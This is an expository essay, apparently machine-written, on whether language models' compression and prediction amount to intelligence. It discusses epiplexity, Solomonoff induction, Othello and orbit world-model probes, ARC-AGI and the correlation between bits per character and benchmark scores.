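Encryption relies on pseudorandom generators, programs that can stretch a random key of, say, 128 bits into a million bits of output. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the key and the generator are enough to reproduce it. But if the generator is secure, no fast program without the key can distinguish the output from coin flips. Solomonoff induction would find the pattern, but a language model trained on the same bits would almost certainly learn nothing.

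Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with limited time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the expected surprise of the data under its probabilities, both in bits. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure this observer can learn. The expected surprise is the data's time-bounded entropy, which the observer has to treat as noise. Coin flips and the output of a secure pseudorandom generator both have almost no epiplexity and a lot of entropy. An alternating string has very little of either.

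AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman play from the rules and a learning procedure, with no human games. The rules and the procedure are simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any information. That is correct for someone with unlimited computing power, who could regenerate the network immediately. Anyone else would need a great deal of computation to get what the network contains, and the older measures don't account for that computation.

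To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a network and add up the amount by which its loss on each token exceeds its final loss. If the loss is 5 bits per token for the first thousand tokens, 4 for the next thousand and 3 from then on, the excess is 3,000 bits, a rough measure of how much the network has learned. A network can therefore reach the same final loss on two datasets but learn much more from one than from the other. Finzi and colleagues also report that training on the same data in a different order can worsen the training loss but improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. This is a reason not to use loss to compare models trained on different data.

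High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learned will help with any particular task. Also, the theory so far proves only that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of their length, which is far slower than the growth Finzi and colleagues see in some natural data.

Time limits also weaken Sutskever's move from compressing Y with the help of X to compressing both together. With unlimited computing, the length of the shortest description of Y given X equals the length of the shortest joint description minus that of X alone, up to a small error. Mathematicians call this symmetry of information. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that it doesn't hold in general under time limits.

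Suppose Y is a pair of 1,000-bit prime numbers and X is their product. Storing X and Y together takes about 2,000 bits, because a program can store the primes and multiply them to get X. Storing X alone also takes about 2,000 bits. The difference is close to zero, so someone who has X should need almost no extra information to get Y. But as long as nobody has a fast way to factor large numbers, a fast program would still need hundreds of bits of hints about one of the primes. A network could therefore compress all its data together very well and still miss much of the information that one part contains about another.

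Goldberg and colleagues survey meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to find short descriptions, or even to recognise that one exists. A typical problem is to decide, given a string, a time limit and a length, whether any program of at most that length prints the string in time. Some results support the compression view quite directly. In several settings, a fast method that did no more than tell compressible data from random data would be enough to build a learning algorithm.

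If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce. So probably no efficient algorithm can approximate Solomonoff induction well on all data. Natural data may be much easier than this worst case, and the survey notes that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The case for language models therefore has to depend on the kind of data they process.

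### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject step 5. The loss reaches its minimum when a model's probabilities match those of its training data, and minimising it doesn't require listing programs or favouring short ones. A perfectly trained model of English therefore reproduces the probabilities of English text. More computing power brings the model closer to this optimum but doesn't change what the optimum is.

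The argument is right about the loss, but it does not specify the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of random programs, for which the best possible predictor is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. The programs used a language with seven instructions, and each ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced a sequence of up to 256 symbols.

Larger networks predicted these sequences better, and all the networks beat a loose benchmark computed from shortened versions of the programs that had generated the data. The Transformers also showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest Transformer matched the optimal predictor in a separate experiment on a simpler kind of source, for which that predictor is known. But Transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training, and Grau-Moya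 and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

Zenil and colleagues don't deny that a network could learn such a procedure. They object to attributing to the loss what came from the choice of data. They make a similar reply to Wan and Mei, who had argued that ordinary language-model training approximates Solomonoff induction. A trained model combined with an arithmetic coder does amount to a family of programs, and a lower loss shortens them, which gives them more weight in Solomonoff's sum. But the sum also includes all other programs, and Wan and Mei have to assume that those hardly matter. Despite the title of Zenil's paper, both sides accept that a network trained to predict can in principle come close to Solomonoff induction. They disagree about whether training on human text achieves this.

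In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained on many kinds of sequences learns to weigh the possible explanations of its input, as Solomonoff's method does. Their account assumes perfect training. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examine what happens when training is only nearly perfect.

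Suppose the ideal predictor gives a source weight w, and an imperfect predictor needs η more bits than the ideal one for a whole sequence, on average over all sources. Li and Teng prove that the imperfect predictor's total squared error on that source is at most about 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w). If w is about one in a million and η is 0.01, this limit is about 11,500, while the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most about 14.

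For infinitely many sources, some predictor does nearly as badly as the gap allows, so the gap isn't just a weakness of the proof. Suppose one source always begins with an opening that almost never occurs elsewhere. A predictor could match the ideal everywhere except after that opening, where it guesses at random for thousands of symbols. Its average loss would be barely higher than the ideal predictor's, but it would fail every time on that source.

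The extra error, averaged over sources in proportion to their weights, is only of order η. A low loss is therefore good evidence about tasks common in the training data but poor evidence about rare ones. Li and Teng suggest that this may explain why some models score well on benchmarks overall but still do badly in unusual cases. Their theorem shows that such failures are compatible with a low loss, but not that real networks fail in this way.

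Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, as predictors of digit sequences from a set of 177,591 small programs. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it never needs more than log2 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the code needs. After 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 extra bits, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the excess levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit but kept growing for others. Neither larger size nor later training clearly reduced the excess.

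This is real evidence that text-trained models of that size don't fall back on simple explanations as Solomonoff's method would. The result probably understates their ability, because they also gave probability to continuations that weren't digits, which may be partly a matter of format. The largest model tested was also less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Zenil and colleagues treat newer systems such as Fable and Astra as more than purely statistical language models, and as better candidates for this kind of induction.

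### Prediction and action

AIXI needs accurate predictions of what would happen if it acted differently, and a low loss doesn't guarantee them. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that even perfect training loss doesn't constrain a model's predictions for actions that never occur in its training data. A model trained on the records of drivers who always brake at red lights could predict those records perfectly and still be wrong about what happens to a driver who accelerates.

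Planning makes the problem worse because a planner picks the action with the best predicted result, which tends to favor actions about which the model is mistakenly optimistic. In the worst case, the penalty for rare actions multiplies Li and Teng's penalty for rare sources. Suwandi also gives a more reassuring bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most the chance of entering poorly covered situations plus the square root of about 0.35 × c × η. Here c is how many times more often than in training a situation may come up before it counts as poorly covered. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is 0.19, which is enough to reverse a close decision but not a clear one.

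Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a situation but not what would happen, because it never acts and then observes the result. Sutton also holds that an intelligent system should keep learning from experience throughout its life, as animals do.

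Legg and Hutter would agree with much of this, since their definition also counts only rewards from action. Sutton's objection applies to the claim that prediction alone is enough. The usual reply is that developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and gets a score for the result. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that most of AIXI's difficulty can in principle be moved into the predictor, which would leave comparatively little for planning to add.

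They also list recent achievements by AI systems, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These are goals by any ordinary standard, so text prediction is hard to dismiss as a starting point. But the systems behind such results were also trained with reinforcement learning and often used explicit search, so their success doesn't show how much prediction contributed.

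More of Sutton's point about lifelong learning still stands. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it adapts only through the text in its context. Under the theory that Li and Teng build on, this counts as learning, because the ideal predictor also improves just by reading more of a sequence. But a context is finite, and Genewein and colleagues still count continual learning and very long tasks among the weaknesses of today's models.

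### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He didn't treat skill alone as intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. By his definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same experience and built-in knowledge, on tasks that differ from what it has already seen.

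Solomonoff induction does very well by this standard, because the bound on its error is also a bound on how much data it needs. But a language model's final loss doesn't show whether the model needed a billion tokens or ten trillion to reach it. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition should therefore prefer a total like tufazip's, which includes the losses from the whole training run.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test his idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver is given the first grid of a new pair and must produce the second. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes CompressARC, a system that tries to solve each puzzle by compressing it. It starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and uses no data from outside that puzzle.

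The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training reduces the total number of bits needed to specify the random numbers and to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to this total, so the network can fill it in any way. The method assumes that the shortest description of the known grids captures the hidden rule, and that the rule then fills in the missing grid correctly. In one puzzle, where the colour of a box depends on its direction from the centre, the system stored a small table that matched colours to directions.

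After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A conventional network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75 percent of the evaluation puzzles. These results are some of the best evidence that compression alone can discover rules from very little data.

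It is less clear how much of CompressARC's success comes from compression. The designers built in a lot of knowledge about the puzzles, for example that a rule usually still holds after the grids are rotated or the colours swapped, and they used the training puzzles to guide that design. Under Chollet's definition, such knowledge counts against a system. CompressARC also can't do things that its layers don't support, such as extending a pattern over a long distance. And the quantity it minimises leaves out the network's own parameters, which would fill 152 kilobytes at two bytes each. A puzzle takes up a few kilobytes at most, so the "compressed" puzzle is much larger than the original once the parameters are included.

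Other approaches score far higher. A brute-force search through hand-written rules, with no neural network, solved 40 percent of a private set of puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent on another set in December 2024. A year later ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, verified a score of 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro. On the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent in February 2026. By Chollet's definition, we can't tell from these scores which system is more intelligent, because the language models were trained on a large part of the internet before they attempted a puzzle, while CompressARC had no pretraining. The scores do show that large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning can produce the skill that the puzzles test, even if inefficiently.

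## Checking what a good predictor has learned

Ilya Sutskever argues that prediction forces understanding, using the example of a model that must predict the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel. A model can predict from grammar alone that a name comes next, and it may favour characters who appear often. To do much better, it has to connect a clue in chapter 3 with an alibi that was disproved in chapter 20.

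*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes a conversation in which Sutskever told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that text is "a projection of the world". He argued that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it. He also told Patel in 2023 that he disagreed that a predictor of human writing can at best match people, though he doubted that next-token prediction would be quite the final form of human-level AI.

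In February 2023, by contrast, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a Xerox photocopier in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. A German construction company had copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three 14.13. The copier used lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, and it had stored one label and reused it for others that looked similar. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly keeps the gist of the web but not the exact words, and that the result doesn't look blurry because ChatGPT fills the gaps with fluent sentences. In a passage that NextDraft's *Blurred Speech* quotes, he attributes hallucinations, the nonsensical answers that models sometimes give to factual questions, to this kind of compression.

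Arithmetic coding is lossless and Chiang describes lossy compression, but the two descriptions fit different uses of the same model. An arithmetic coder sends extra bits wherever the model's prediction is poor, and those bits make the copy exact. When ChatGPT writes an answer, it has no such corrections, only its parameters and the conversation. Llama 2's 7 billion parameters fill 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its 2 trillion training tokens would fill roughly 8,000. Sutskever and Chiang can therefore agree that a model discards nearly all of its training text. They disagree about whether what remains is closer to the rules that produced the text or to a blurred record of its wording.

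### Why average loss cannot settle it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detective novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects, and that a model's average loss on it is 2 bits per token. A model that can't follow the plot gives the murderer's name a probability of 1/10, for a loss of 3.3 bits on the name. A model that identifies the murderer gives it 9/10, for a loss of 0.15 bits. The difference is about 3.2 bits out of 200,000, which lowers the average loss from 2 to 1.99997. Another model that can't follow the plot, but saves 0.01 bits on each of the book's 6,000 commas, saves 60 bits and gets the better score.

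The example is a little unfair to Sutskever, because a model that follows the plot also predicts many earlier tokens better, such as who turns pale when the police call. And once a model predicts commas about as well as anyone can, any further improvement has to come from harder tokens. Small gains at a low loss may therefore mean more than large gains at a high one. But the average doesn't show which hard tokens the model predicts better, which could be murderers' names or famous quotations it memorised. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model or test it on new tasks.

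### Networks that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known attempt to look inside a predictor used Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small Transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square, and the network was not given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on test games was 0.02 percent.

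Li and colleagues then looked for the board with probes, small classifiers that learn to read a fact from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The best probe misread 1.7 percent of squares, while the same kind of probe misread about a quarter of them in an untrained network. That probe was fairly complex, and simpler linear ones, which only add up weighted numbers, misread at least a fifth of the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right for up to 99.6 percent of them.

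A network might contain information that it never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal board. They changed one disc at a time and compared the network's preferred moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that could arise in play, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the internal board alone. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have copied its responses to those positions from any transcript, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a blurry record. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

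The internal board is less reliable than these results suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often works out the legal moves before the layer where the complete board first appears. That late in the game, most of the empty squares may be legal anyway, so a shortcut can work. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 percent by move 58. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01 percent covered only the network's first choice.

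The training games also matter. A network that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games chose an illegal move as its first choice 5.17 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which such a network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) points out that human chess games cover only a small, strategically meaningful part of legal play. A network can predict these games well without learning rules that hold in the rest of legal play. Human writing is a similarly narrow sample of what people could write, so language models may well have the same problem.

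A network that only has to predict the next move still stores a board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces the training signal for such features to three sources. The first is the next token itself. The second is later tokens, because a Transformer can look back at what it computed earlier, so training favours storing things that will be useful later. The third is the network's use of the same parameters at every position, which makes a skill it needs at one position available at the others.

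For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, Rofin and colleagues found no clear contribution from the first source, and the total push toward representing them was about half as strong as for the other squares. This supports Sutskever's view that next-token training can build more structure than predicting the next token requires, and it explains why the extra structure is fragile.

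Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, observed the same weakness by looking at what networks output. They fine-tuned Othello networks (trained them further on a new task) to output the entire board. The networks often produced boards with some wrong discs but the right set of legal moves. An unreliable board can still be useful. After fine-tuning, a Transformer pretrained on Othello judged which colour had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that pretraining.

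### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the fact that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

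Researchers trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in these predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), where m1 is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

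They also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the coordinates of a simulated orbit and the force at about 2 percent of the points, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to guess that gravity was involved. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three, so the test measured whether they would apply it without being told it was relevant.

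Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and read the force from it with a linear probe. Across 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe applied directly to the coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network's processing must account for much of the probe's accuracy.

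This is good evidence that fine-tuning is unreliable. It can also suggest that a network has learned something it hasn't. In a supernova simulation that a network predicted badly, the probe found almost no trace of the target energy, but fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, apparently by learning the task from scratch. The evidence that the orbit network had learned Newton's law is weaker. The probe's estimates were off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula that fitted them best contained Newton's inverse square plus an unexplained remainder. Internò and colleagues partly blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. But the five strange laws came from a larger set of about 9,000 systems, in which the masses varied, according to Vafa and colleagues.

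Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training, a network treats neighbouring tokens as no more related than any other two. After training, the network's map of space was still distorted, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as plain numbers and varied how much of the preceding sequence the network could use.

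A network given the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998 out of 1, and the force less well, at about 0.9. One given only the last two positions scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse. So the same kind of network can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it gets.

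The network that had learned Kepler's ellipses made smaller prediction errors, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone comparing the two networks by their errors would have picked the one without the deeper law. This is a serious problem for the idea that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, at least when a good shortcut exists. Still, that orbits are ellipses is a real discovery, so "blurry copy" would be a poor description of this network too.

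More data and larger networks may not be enough to solve the problem. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five network designs under 25 test conditions. Pretraining, more complex data and larger networks each helped in some conditions, but did not reliably produce accurate predictions in unfamiliar ones.

### Human categories and machine categories

Most concepts have no equation to check a model against, so Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used human judgments as the standard in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated, for example, how typical a robin is as a bird. For more than 40 models, they extracted the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model and had a program sort the words into clusters.

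On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters matched the human categories at about 0.55. Predicting text better did not seem to help much. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Agreement within categories was much weaker. For most models, human ratings of typicality correlated with the model's measure of similarity at below 0.2.

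Shani and colleagues also gave every grouping a two-part score. The first part is how many bits of information a word's group gives about which word it is, and the second is how widely the words in each group are spread inside the model. Lower is better on both. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" detail that makes their thinking more flexible.

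That conclusion seems too strong. The clustering program minimises the spread within groups, which is half of the score, so it had a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The score also measures how compactly words fall into groups, which has little to do with how many bits a model needs for a text. Shani and colleagues found no clear correlation between the score and results on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, so this doesn't count against a link between loss and ability. The weak match on typicality is more informative, but it concerns a model's internal numbers for words, not its answers. A current chatbot would almost certainly say, if asked, that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

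### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Shani's co-authors, has also argued that language models are limited by the way they write, however well they predict. A model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.001, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

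The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. If 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each contain 1,000 errors in total, the average error rate is still 0.001. But if those errors all fall in 100 difficult answers, ten in each, 90 percent of the answers are right. Dependence between errors can also make the results worse. The championship Othello network made more errors after a few unusual moves, so for a network like that, one error makes the next more likely.

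The second assumption is that the model can't recover from an error. If it corrects 95 percent of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.00005, and 95 percent of 1,000-token outputs contain no uncorrected errors. In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, small errors grew when the network had to continue an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong histories. With a moderate amount of noise, its orbits stayed close to the true ones.

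A reliable checker helps even more. Suppose a proof of 10,000 tokens consists of ten parts of 1,000 tokens, and each attempt at a part succeeds 37 percent of the time. Someone who can check only the finished proof needs about 22,000 attempts at the whole proof, but checking each part separately reduces this to fewer than three attempts per part on average, or about 27 in total.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. If LeCun's formula applied with an error rate near 0.001, a success of this length would be extremely unlikely. The result also goes beyond what Chiang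 described in 2023, since the web contained no proof of the conjecture for a model to blur.

The proof doesn't show how often such attempts fail, because one published success could follow many failures. It also doesn't refute LeCun's argument as it applies to a model that writes a single answer without revising or checking it. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can recognise a correct proof. No comparable checker exists for a legal opinion or a business plan, so errors in those may go uncaught much more often.

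Reinforcement learning matters more for Sutskever's claim than for LeCun's. LeCun's argument is about generating text one token at a time, which a model still does after reinforcement learning. Long correct proofs therefore count against his argument however the model acquired its skill. Sutskever's argument is about what prediction alone can teach, but the systems behind the 2026 proofs also went through reinforcement learning, which encourages a model to check its work and abandon failed approaches. Pachocki and Kaplan differ on whether that training draws out abilities the model already had or teaches new ones, and the proofs don't settle the question. It would help to test the same model on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of attempts and the same checker.

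## Testing whether better compression goes with higher benchmark scores

The indicator claim depends only on whether models that compress text better also do better on tests of ability, not on what a network represents internally. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues made the first broad check of this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*.

### The first broad test

Huang and colleagues measured the bits per character of 31 public models on three kinds of text: web pages for general knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. Each collection had about 100 to 130 million characters. They used the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Every model had 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context improves compression but doesn't help on benchmarks with short questions.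 They tested only base models, since later training shifts a model from predicting arbitrary text to predicting answers to requests.

They then compared bits per character with average scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was -0.93 overall and about -0.95 within each of the three fields. (A correlation of -1 would put every model exactly on a downward-sloping line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.) The typical model's average score was 3.1 points off the line. Rewording a benchmark's prompt can move a score by several points, so the fit could hardly have been much closer.

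The fit is still too loose to rank similar models. Suppose the line predicts that one model will beat another by 2 points. If each model's score typically misses the line by 3.1 points, independently of the other's, the model predicted to lose will score higher about a third of the time.

The overall figure also rests on at most 19 of the 31 models, because the other twelve specialize in code or mathematics and Huang and colleagues tested them only in their own field. The 19 general-purpose models come from seven developers. If these models were independent, a measured correlation of -0.93 would be compatible with a true value from about -0.82 to -0.97. But seven of them are Llama models from Meta, so the uncertainty is larger.

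The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, the correlation was -0.89 with web pages and -0.93 with textbooks. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone. It is plausible that the best text depends on the skill, but this means that someone who picks the text after seeing the scores can make the correlation look stronger. Huang and colleagues chose their three main collections by simple rules, so this is more of a worry for people who reuse the method.

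Huang and colleagues also left the three Qwen models, from Alibaba, out of the mathematics analysis. For each test question, they looked at the 20% of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the question was probably in the model's training data. Qwen's were suspiciously high on two mathematics benchmarks, and its scores were above the line. The exclusion seems justified, because the evidence for it did not come from the scores. DeepSeek's code models were also above their line, and the researchers suspected private training data similar to the tests, but they had no way to check and kept the models in. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model far from the line is a real counterexample or a result of contaminated training data.

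### When the line became a curve

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, plotted newer code models on the same kind of chart and found no clear relation. They attributed much of this to distorted scores. A base model that can write the right function may surround it with other text, or write "todo" where the code should go, so the automatic grader has nothing to run. Other models' pretraining data included instructions and answers, which inflated their scores.

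The remedy, Format Annealing, is a short round of extra training that teaches every model the expected answer format. It uses 4,995 programming examples from public sources that the models had probably already seen, rewritten in the style of the benchmarks. Training stops once only 1 percent of a model's answers on a test set are empty, to limit how much the model learns about programming itself. For StarCoder2-3B, a small code model, empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

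Xuyang and colleagues then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in many programming languages. Bits per character now had a correlation of -0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. The typical error of this fit was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line through the plain scores. That comparison probably makes the logarithmic fit look better than it is, because one error is on a logarithmic scale and the other apparently isn't.

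A curve of this kind can easily look like a straight line over a short range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 at 0.3 bits per character, 40 at 0.4, 20 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.6. If a researcher tests only models between 0.30 and 0.35 bits, their scores run from 80 down to 57. In the middle of that range, the curve gives 67 and a straight line gives 68, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. Between 0.3 and 0.6 bits, the difference is obvious, since the curve gives 28 in the middle and a line gives 45.

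The choice of formula matters most for extrapolation. On the curve, each saving of 0.1 bits doubles the score, so later gains in compression raise it much more than early ones. But the curve can't continue for long either, because at 0.2 bits it predicts a score of 160 out of 100. Both formulas describe the range of models tested better than they predict the next model's score.

The relation was also less consistent for individual skills. Results for code repair were widely scattered, and the fit was worse for SQL, a database language, than for Python. On one multilingual benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters clearly beat an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, solely because of its results in C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues concede that bits per character is not yet accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score.

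### Compression inside the model

"Compression" sometimes means something different in this literature. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measured how compactly a model arranges its internal numbers, not how many bits it needs for a text. A model represents a word as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. By an earlier measure, a model is more compressed if its points fill a smaller volume.

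Across 18 models from three families, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.935 with model size but only 0.445 with average benchmark scores. The two correlations differ because the measure depends on volume, which is the product of the points' spread in every direction. Reducing the spread in one direction from a thousandth to a millionth makes the volume a thousand times smaller, even if that direction contained only noise. Zang and colleagues call this effect compression hacking.

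Zang and colleagues tried three corrections. The first gives more weight to directions in which the points vary a lot, the second compares the unevenness of the spread with the volume, and the third raises the smallest spreads before calculating the volume. The correlations with benchmark scores rose to 0.917, 0.926 and 0.965. However, they designed the corrections after studying models from the same three families, so the corrections still need to be tested on models from other families.

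Within each model family, the original measure's correlation with ability was between 0.83 and 1.00. It failed only when Zang and colleagues compared models from different families. A loss figure that tracks ability well among one company's models could likewise fail between companies, though none of this is evidence for or against bits per character.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Huang and colleagues restricted their claim to well-trained models, because a weak model may show no trace of an ability that a stronger one has. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, models' abilities can change abruptly even while their loss falls smoothly.

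In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules create most of the jumps. Suppose a task requires getting all ten tokens of an answer right, and each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss per token, from 1 bit to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The probability of getting a single token right then rises gradually, from 50 percent to 71, 84 and 92 percent. The probability of getting all ten right is that number to the tenth power, so it rises from 0.1 percent to 3, 18 and 42 percent. On a 200-question test, the smallest model would most likely score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in larger models. But the average number of wrong tokens per answer would fall steadily, from 5 to 2.9, 1.6 and 0.8.

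Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Their argument implies that many of the jumps are predictable in principle, but the jumps still matter because someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with even one wrong digit.

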